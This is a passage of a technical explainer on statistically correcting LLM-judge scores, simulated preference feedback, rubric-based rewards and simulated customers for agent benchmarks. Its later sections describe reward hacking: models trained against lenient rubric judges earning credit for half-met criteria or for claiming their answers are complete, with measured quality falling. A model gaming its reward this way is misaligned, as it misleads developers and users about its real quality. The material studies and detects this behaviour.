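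Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even plain prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned version reaches the lowest variance possible. The table applies the formulas to the same judge, with 200 randomly chosen labels and unlimited verdicts.

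| Method | Standard error (points) | Width of 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 13.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.6 | 17.9 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 3.1 | 12.1 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 2.8 | 11.0 |

Real comparisons between strong models are harder for judges. Chen and colleagues took human votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models and used 10% of them, or 41 to 49 votes per pair, to correct GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges' sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing gives 1. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain prediction-powered inference and 0.27 to 0.30 with the tuned version, where a width of 1 would exclude nothing. Those human votes alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula, so the judges seem to have added nothing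 here.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for estimating the benefit in advance. If r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones,

effective labels = labels / (1 − r² × (1 − labels / all answers))

For the judge in the table, r² is 0.375, so 200 labels among 5,000 answers are as useful as about 310 labels without the judge. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4, which for yes-or-no labels corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. If r² is below 0.2, or kappa is below about 0.43, the judge is not worth using.

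A judge's scores need correcting even when its agreement with human labels is high. In Arawjo's simulations, uncorrected scores from a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false findings about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For many other agreement measures, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) similarly reports that naive confidence intervals never contained the true value, whereas intervals that combined a bias correction with resampling contained it about 95% of the time.

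### When the labeled answers differ from the test set

Prediction-powered inference requires the labeled answers to be a random sample of the answers under test. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the share of good answers to differ between the labeled set and the test set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

Suppose a developer reuses labels from an older test in which 75% of the answers were good. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 also accepts 75% of those answers. Its two kinds of error cancel, so its average error appears to be zero. On a new test where only 50% of the answers are good, the judge accepts 60%. Plain prediction-powered inference leaves the score at 60%, and the tuned version, with λ estimated from the old labels, raises it to 66%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern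 in simulations.

This robustness disappears if the judge's error rates change as well. A judge that favors long answers will have lower specificity on a test where the bad answers are long. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers and then combining the results, which takes more labels.

Tuned prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice when people can label a random sample of the current model's answers. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when only old labels are available and there is good reason to think the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the old ones.

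### Too few labels and shared calibration sets

A developer with 15 labels, 12 of them for good answers, has to estimate the specificity from the other three. If the judge is also weak, sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, and a slight error in estimating it can greatly change the corrected score. Lee and colleagues calculate how many labels the Rogan–Gladen correction needs before its average error is smaller than the raw score's. In theory, three are enough when sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, but about 30 are needed when both are 0.6, and about 110 when both are 0.55. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the correction was still noticeably biased with 20 labels. At a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of tuned prediction-powered inference.

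Arawjo's software does not apply a correction with fewer than 15 human labels per model, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. Those are minimums for trustworthy statistics, and the intervals will still be wide. The developer should choose the labeled answers at random and not use them to improve the judge's prompt. A judge adjusted to fit those answers looks more accurate on them than it is on others, so the correction will be too small. When comparing models, people should label all the models' answers to the same prompts so that the difficulty of the prompts largely cancels out.

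Reusing one calibration set for several models saves labels, but it can rank the models in the wrong order. In the earlier example, the judge had a specificity of 0.7 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. If the developer corrects both scores with the first model's error rates, the second model's corrected score is (0.64 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.57. The second model then appears seven points ahead when it is two points behind, which is a larger error than in the raw scores.

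*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The answer key gives the true scores. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points when Mistral Large is the judge. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

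| Method | Math (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, tuned, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

With shared labels, the correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence in both subjects. Separate labels avoided this, but the Rogan–Gladen interval for biology was too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead in biology but overestimated its lead. Across both judges and two sizes of calibration set, three of its four biology intervals lay entirely above the true lead.

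Fiedler recommends checking J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, for each model. In biology, the Mistral Large judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5, a clear sign that the two models should not share labels. The Gemma judge had the same trouble with Gemma 3's answers. In math, the difference between the two values could have been due to chance, yet sharing labels still failed. A judge can also need different corrections for two models with the same J. For example, if its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7 for one model, and the reverse for the other, J is 0.6 for both. Checking J requires labels for every model, so sharing a calibration set saves less labeling than it seems to.

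### When only bounds on the errors are known

If a developer knows only roughly how often a judge errs, perhaps from tests on similar answers, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a range instead of a single score. Suppose the raw score is 0.60, the sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95, and the specificity is between 0.65 and 0.75. The true score is lowest if the judge accepts as many answers as these bounds allow, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65, which gives (0.60 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.42. It is highest at the opposite bounds, which give 0.58. More verdicts from the judge can't narrow this range, because it comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

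*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives such ranges and explains why the bounds must come from information other than the judges' verdicts. Estimates based on verdicts alone typically depend on the judges making independent errors, but errors within a panel are often correlated. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a range whenever the calibration set doesn't cover the kind of agent being tested, and a set of possible ranks instead of a single order. Its protocol has not yet been tested with live judges.

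Bounds on the judge's error rates can also support a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses them to make statistical tests more powerful. If the bounds contain the judge's true error rates, the test's false positive rate stays within its stated level in large samples. If the judge makes more errors than the bounds allow, the false positive rate can exceed that level.

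When a few labels are available, a developer can estimate the bounds on the judge's error rates and the score from the same data. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, find the failure rate and judge error rates that best fit all the labels, but keep the error rates within ranges estimated from the human-labeled answers. This stops a handful of unusual labels from producing an implausible result. They tested the method with open-weight judges, including Llama 3.3 70B judging the safety of another model's answers. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of tuned prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels.

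Wrong bounds can bias the estimate. If they stay fixed, collecting more data does not remove the bias, and the advantage in variance fades. When failures are rare, the most damaging mistake is to wrongly estimate how often the judge flags acceptable answers, because nearly all the answers are acceptable.

### Why a judge often saves less than half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased correction can do better than collecting twice as many human labels if the judge's verdicts match the true labels no more often than the evaluated model is right. This holds even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, provided they match the true labels at least half the time.

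The researchers first prove that, for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method has lower variance than tuned prediction-powered inference, which can make each label worth at most 1 / (1 − r²) labels. They then prove that r² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. If the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, its 100 mistakes are all right answers that it rejected. Half of its 200 rejections are then mistaken, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. For each wrong answer the judge misses, it makes one fewer correct rejection and one fewer mistaken one, so the share is still half.

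A yes-or-no label that is 1 with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). Without the judge, the 1,000 labels have a total variance of 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90. With the best possible judge, the 800 accepted answers are certainly right and add no variance, while the 200 rejected ones add 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50. Each human label used with the judge is therefore worth 90 / 50 = 1.8 labels used without it. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the same calculation gives 1.4. The factor approaches two only as the model approaches a perfect score.

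The limit is lower still for a judge that is a weaker version of the candidate. Suppose the judge answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks the candidate by comparing answers, and the candidate is right wherever the judge is. The judge then marks as wrong every additional question the candidate gets right, so better models get lower raw scores. Dorner and colleagues show that, in this case, correcting the scores makes each human label worth at most 1.125 human labels used without the judge.

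In their experiments, savings of more than half were rare. On MMLU, they occurred only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the savings factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, instead of its final choice, helped somewhat. The factor then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

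The theorem assumes that the developer picks answers for labeling at random and that judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. That can happen when the judge has a reference answer, or when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that accept some bias, such as Shen and colleagues'.

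The same is true of win rates near 50%, because any useful judge agrees with raters more often than that. But the factor 1 / (1 − r²) still applies, and it can be less favorable for evenly matched models. If there are no ties and the judge and the raters each choose each model half the time, r equals Cohen's kappa. At 65% agreement, or a kappa of 0.30, 1,000 human votes are worth about 1,100. At 85% agreement, they would be worth about 2,000. At a kappa of 0.17, the highest in JudgeArena's comparison of judges, they would be worth about 1,030.

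A developer whose judge is about as strong as the candidate can therefore expect to collect at least half as many human labels as the evaluation would need without a judge. If that costs too much, giving the judge reference answers or tests to check against is likely to help more than collecting more verdicts.

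## Simulated feedback for training and for choosing training methods

Training a model on preferences takes far more verdicts than testing one. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Simulated raters can replace people while a developer is deciding which training method to use, or they can supply the verdicts that train the released model. The first large experiment with simulated raters showed that these two uses call for different raters.

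### AlpacaFarm's simulated raters

In 2023 there was little public evidence about which methods of learning from preferences worked best, because each trial required thousands of human comparisons. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built AlpacaFarm, a simulator meant to make such trials cheap. A developer would try several methods on simulated comparisons, pick the best, and only then pay people for the comparisons used to train the real model.

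The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with answers. This starting model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and simulated raters chose between them. Of the 13 simulated raters, five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in format and in the number of worked examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts asked the rater to prefer long or short answers. A high temperature made each simulated rater somewhat inconsistent. During training, a program also flipped 25% of the choices at random.

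The flips shrink a lead without reversing it, as a judge's random errors do. The researchers left them out when testing models because they would only have added noise.

The test measured each model's win rate against Davinci003 on 805 instructions from five public collections. The researchers chose the mix to resemble what people had typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca, an earlier Stanford model. Across 11 systems, win rates on the 805 instructions correlated closely with those on 200 instructions from the demonstration (r² = 0.97).

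To compare simulated feedback with human feedback, the researchers tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed most with the researchers' own judgments, though the paper's list of limitations gives the number as 13. They later dropped one whose verdicts matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That person may well have been guessing, but dropping people who disagree with GPT-4 also raises the remaining raters' average agreement with it.

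The pool of simulated raters agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of comparisons, and a fourth crowdworker agreed with it on 66%. People and the pool both favored longer answers (62% of the time for people, 64% for the pool) and answers containing lists (69% and 63%).

### Ranking training methods in simulation

Dubois and colleagues then trained models with each method twice, once on simulated verdicts and once on human ones. Best-of-1024 does no further training of the chat model. It generates 1,024 answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers selected in this way. Binary FeedME has no reward model and simply fine-tunes on the preferred answer in each pair. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that maximizes the average of

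reward − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The second term penalizes answers that the starting model would have been unlikely to write, which keeps the trained model from drifting too far.

The table gives win rates in percent against Davinci003, with standard errors of 1 to 2 points. For the four methods that learn from preferences, the first column shows a model trained and tested on simulated verdicts, and the second shows one trained and tested on human verdicts. Each of the other rows shows the same model in both columns.

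| Model or method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Starting model (10,000 examples) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98. For only the models the researchers trained themselves, it is 0.94, equivalent to swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six. The agreement is too close to be luck, but it covers only a few methods, all starting from the same small model.

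The human and simulated rankings differ in two places. People preferred the starting model to the one fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, while the simulated raters ranked them the other way round. Both gaps are less than two standard errors, so there may be no real disagreement. People also put PPO slightly ahead of ChatGPT, while the simulation put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead. The two columns describe different PPO models, and the one trained on human verdicts was much better.

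### How a consistent judge hides over-optimization

When the researchers used a single GPT-4 prompt for both training and testing, the results were misleading about how long to train. A single prompt would have been simpler to run than the pool of 13, though, and some of the GPT-4 prompts agreed with people at least as well as the whole pool did. The best of them agreed on 68% of comparisons.

When people supplied the verdicts, a model's win rate rose at first as its reward model score increased, then fell. This over-optimization began early. PPO did best after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run, and picking the best of about 16 answers worked better than picking from many more. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not decline, and best-of-1024 scored much higher than PPO, although people preferred PPO. A developer who relied on that prompt would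 have chosen the wrong method and over-optimized it.

The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the labels. They measured how often one verdict differed from the majority of three others on the same pair. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the pool with flips, 26% for the pool without flips and 10% for the single prompt. A reward model can learn a consistent preference quite accurately, but one trained on noisy labels makes more scoring errors. The harder a method searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find answers that exploit those errors.

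Most of the effect came from the random flips. Without flips, neither the pool of 13 nor the single prompt showed over-optimization, but the single prompt with flips seemed to. The researchers tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the verdicts and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced the decline. This tuned the simulator to behave like people in this respect, so a developer with a different judge or a larger model would probably need some human data to find the right rate again.

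### Why the realistic simulator trained a worse model

Crowdworkers also compared answers from Davinci003 with those from models trained on simulated verdicts. The PPO model trained on verdicts from the noisy pool won 43% of comparisons, no better than the starting model's 44%. PPO trained on verdicts from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and PPO trained on human verdicts won 55%.

The more realistic simulator therefore produced the worse model. Flipping a quarter of the verdicts halves the preferred answer's lead in every pair, and a reward model then needs roughly four times as many pairs to learn a preference equally well. Imitating people's inconsistency is useful when choosing a training method, because it shows how the method will cope with human data. It only does harm when the simulated verdicts are the final training data for a model to be released, and those verdicts should come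 from the most consistent judge that agrees well with people.

Even with a good simulation, a developer who switches between simulated and human verdicts has to tune the method again, because the best penalty weight β was 0.002 with simulated verdicts and 0.02 with human ones.

AlpacaFarm depended on OpenAI's commercial models and assumed a judge much stronger than the model being trained. An open-weight model could now do the judging, and randomly flipping verdicts requires no model, but the 65% agreement and the matching rankings apply only to the original pool of judges.

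### AI feedback and self-rewarding training

Anthropic had already trained a model on another model's verdicts in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The method started with prompts likely to draw harmful answers and a short list of written principles. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used these choices, together with human verdicts on helpfulness, to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human verdicts about harm. As Dubois and colleagues point out, Anthropic added no noise to the verdicts because it wanted a better model rather than a realistic simulation.

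Self-rewarding training, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, uses one model to both write and score answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a training pair. After training on many such pairs, the new model repeats the process. The researchers started from the open-weight Llama 2 70B, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose with each round. GPT-4, not the model itself, judged that test, but the answers also grew longer, and GPT-4 was known to favor longer answers.

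### Olmo 3's preference pairs

A developer can also make preference pairs without any verdicts, by pairing an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model and assuming that the strong model's answer is better. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 did this for its fully open models. These include Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

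For Olmo 3 Think, the preferred answer in each pair came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, both open-weight models. Ai2 trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each answer, a program calculates how much training has raised the log probability of its tokens, on average. Calling this the gain, the loss for a pair is

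loss = −log logistic[β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer)]

with β set to 5. Before training both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the preferred answer's average log probability by 0.1 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.1, the loss becomes −log logistic(1), or 0.31.

Pairing preferred answers with rejected ones can improve a model even when the preferred answers are no longer worth imitating. An early 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, apparently because they were worse than the answers the model had already learned from. Training instead on the same answers paired with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B raised the average to 72.9, though the IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

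Ai2 made some of Olmo 3 Instruct's pairs with the two Qwen models and others with a commercial model, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored four answers to each prompt, and Ai2 kept the best and the worst. At first the answers came from a pool of mostly strong models, and the four were often too similar for Olmo to learn much from the pairs. Ai2 then made sure that two of the four came from weaker models. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter development version.

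| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | BigBench-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4.1's verdicts, first attempt | 55.4 | 51.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4.1's verdicts, weak models and worst answers included | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| Strong and weak Qwen models, no judge | 57.6 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds of pairs | 60.4 | 66.9 | 49.8 |

Training on the pairs made without a judge worked as well, on average, as training on those from GPT-4.1. Combining the two sets raised the average score by almost three points, but more than two-thirds of that gain came from BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Leaving out the commercial judge would therefore have lowered Ai2's average on the other eight benchmarks by about one point.

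These pairs also have a length bias, because larger models tend to write more. For chat prompts, Ai2 kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some math scores, but the staff who tried the models almost always preferred the more concise version.

### Olmo 3's training judge

The last stage of training for Olmo 3 Think was reinforcement learning. Programs checked the answers to math problems, coding tasks and prompts with precise constraints. For general chat, the reward came from Qwen3 32B, which Ai2 ran on its own machines with thinking mode off. The model received the conversation, the answer and any reference answer, and produced a short explanation and a score. About a fifth of the 105,000 prompts were general chat.

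The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the training method compared each reward with the group's average:

advantage = reward of this answer − mean reward of the eight answers

If four answers score 0.9 and four score 0.5, the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2, and training makes the first four more likely. The advantages stay the same if the judge scores every answer too high by the same amount. But if all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Ai2's software discards such groups.

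The judge's scores rose steadily while the 7-billion-parameter Think model was training, but the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 50.6 to 52.1, not much more than the typical variation between repeated runs. The 32-billion-parameter Think model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 78.6 before reinforcement learning to 74.2 after 750 steps and 69.1 after 2,300. Over the same period, its IFBench score rose from 34.4 to 68.1. Most of the training rewarded other skills, so the judge may not have caused the drop in the chat score. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and report that this did not lead to over-optimization, but a developer who cares mainly about chat would have reason to stop earlier.

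Qwen models supplied the preferred answers, the rejected answers and the chat rewards for Olmo 3 Think. These steps needed no commercial judge, but the project still used a commercial model, GPT-4.1, to write test cases for some of the coding data and to reword some of the chat prompts.

### Rewards from rubrics

A single score doesn't show what was good about an answer. Many developers now give the judge a rubric written for the particular prompt and have it mark each criterion as met or not. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a program check as the simplest rubric, with one criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining program checks on closed problems with rubrics on open questions worked better than using either alone.

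Each criterion has a weight w, which is negative for faults. The reward is

(weights of desired criteria met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / sum of the sizes of all weights

Suppose a medical question has a rubric with a weight of 3 for stating the right dose, 2 for advising a visit to a doctor and −1 for recommending an unnecessary test. An answer that states the right dose but recommends neither a doctor's visit nor the test scores (3 + 1) / 6 = 0.67.

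In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains hard against such scores. "Reward hacking" means exploiting a flawed reward, the behavior behind over-optimization. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions and used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. Before training, they compared possible judges' verdicts on each criterion with the panel's majority verdict. All figures in the table are percentages.

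| Judge | Weights | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medical | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Commercial | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Open | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Commercial | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Open | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 |

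The two open-weight models from OpenAI nearly match GPT-5 and clearly beat GPT-4o-mini. One of the three panel members is also an OpenAI model, which may slightly favor the two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is also open-weight, marked about a third of all criteria as met when the panel judged them unmet, so whether a judge is open-weight doesn't indicate whether it is strict enough.

The researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as judges. With GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting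 an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

Even with a strict judge, a second problem arose in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

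*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same split in medical consultations. After rubric training, a model's score for covering what it should rose by five points, but its score for appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. When comparing answers without a rubric, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in nearly all. Neither study had people compare the final answers, so the evidence that quality fell comes from other model judges, though they are from several model families.

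### Preference leakage

Judges can also favor a model because of the data it learned from. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that score a "student", a model trained on answers from the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers and had the three original models compare the students in pairs.

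For two students, A and B, their leakage score starts from how far each student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate over both teachers:

excess = (win rate with own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The score is the mean of the two excesses. If A wins 60% of comparisons with teacher A as judge and 40% with teacher B, A's average is 50% and its excess is 10/50, or 20%. B's excess is also 20%, so the score is 20%. The table shows averages over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

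| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means that a student wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other student's teacher is. But all the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may judge so similarly that neither favored its own student over the other's. The score measures how judges differ and uses no human verdicts, so it can't show which judge was closer to human preferences.

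The score depended heavily on how closely the judge and teacher were related. Using the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the researchers replaced the judges with other models from the same companies. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with closely related models such as GPT-4 Turbo, and to 2.8% with older ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding a model between teacher and student hardly lowered the score, which was still 19% to 22% when a student of the judge wrote the training answers for a new student.

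The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% when the model learned to copy the teacher's answers, and 5.2% when it was trained with DPO on the teacher's verdicts about other answers. The lower figure is reassuring for developers who use a judge only to choose between their own model's answers. The score also rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold.

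The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their students, but a small classifier identified the right student 82% of the time, so the students had evidently picked up recognizable habits. The researchers also repeated the test with a newer Gemini judge. In that version, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when Qwen3-8B rewrote the answers to remove their style. Removing formatting had a similar effect, and changing the wording had a smaller one.

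These results matter for testing Olmo 3 because judges from the Qwen and GPT families could favor it. Its developers trained it partly on answers from Qwen models, and GPT-4.1 wrote some of the answers for the Instruct version. The JudgeArena case study used Gemma 4 31B, which is less closely related to Olmo 3, although Gemma 3 models wrote some of the candidate answers that GPT-4.1 scored.

### Catching a score that rises without quality

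The basic precaution is to test the model with a different judge from the one that trained it, preferably from another family. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge related to the training judge also detected the decline, but made it look smaller. The related judge passed the trained model's answers where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them on nearly half of the criteria written by physicians, up from about a quarter before training.

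*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Training goes wrong when it raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. A single test at the end can't separate bias from quality, but repeated tests can help. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If the training judge's score rises while the other's falls, that is a warning sign, because a fixed difference in strictness would keep the gap between their scores constant.

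Developers can also make the training judge harder to fool. Some models learn to claim that their answers are correct and complete, and a judge may give credit for the claim. *OPD Before RL* (2026) has the judge quote the text that satisfies each content criterion and then checks the quotation. Regrading answers this way lowered their scores. In one run, all eight answers had received full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric provided no training signal for those prompts.

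Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the trained model's own prompt, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculate

gap = average log probability of these answers without the rubric − average log probability with it

The gap is usually negative and moves toward zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising almost to the end and gave no sign that training should stop. Anyone training an open-weight model can calculate the gap, but it only measures how well the model has learned the rubric. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the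 untrained model.

Li and colleagues tested several corrections for preference leakage on pairs of answers that humans had judged, where one answer in each pair came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They used the human verdicts to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored that model than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points with no correction, 18.3 with a prompt warning against the bias, and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Paraphrasing the answers had seemed promising in the other experiment, but here it left the difference at 18.7. Adjusting the scores with a held-out set worked best, reducing the difference to 7.3.

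## Evaluating conversations and agent tasks

A developer can test single answers with a saved list of prompts. In a conversation, each of the user's messages depends on the model's last reply, so someone has to play the user. An agent is a language model that can call tools, which are programs that look up or change data. It may report success after changing the wrong booking or nothing at all, so an evaluation has to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

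### How τ-bench simulates a customer

In *τ-bench* (tau-bench), Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) have one language model play a customer while another, the agent, works for a shop or an airline. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The simulated customer receives an instruction that the agent never sees. It contains personal details, preferences and a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent must follow a policy and has tools for reading and changing the company's database. The two models take turns until the customer sends a stop signal. Developers may also set a limit in case the signal never comes. *MAD-OPD* (2026), for example, ended each run of a later version of the benchmark after 300 steps.

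A program then compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The agent passes only if the two are identical and its messages contain any information the customer had to obtain.

A customer service agent has to work every time, so the benchmark also reports pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed. If c of n attempts succeeded,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

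With 8 successes in 10 attempts, pass^1 is 0.80, but pass^4, which requires all four attempts to succeed, is 70/210, or 0.33. The similar-looking pass@4, which requires only one success in four, is 1.

In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated customer can take actions as well as talk. In a new set of telecom tasks, the customer has a mock phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. A program assembles each task from functions that create a fault (such as switching on airplane mode), fix it, and check that the phone has service again. Combining these functions produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. Agents scored about 20 points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled all the tools themselves.

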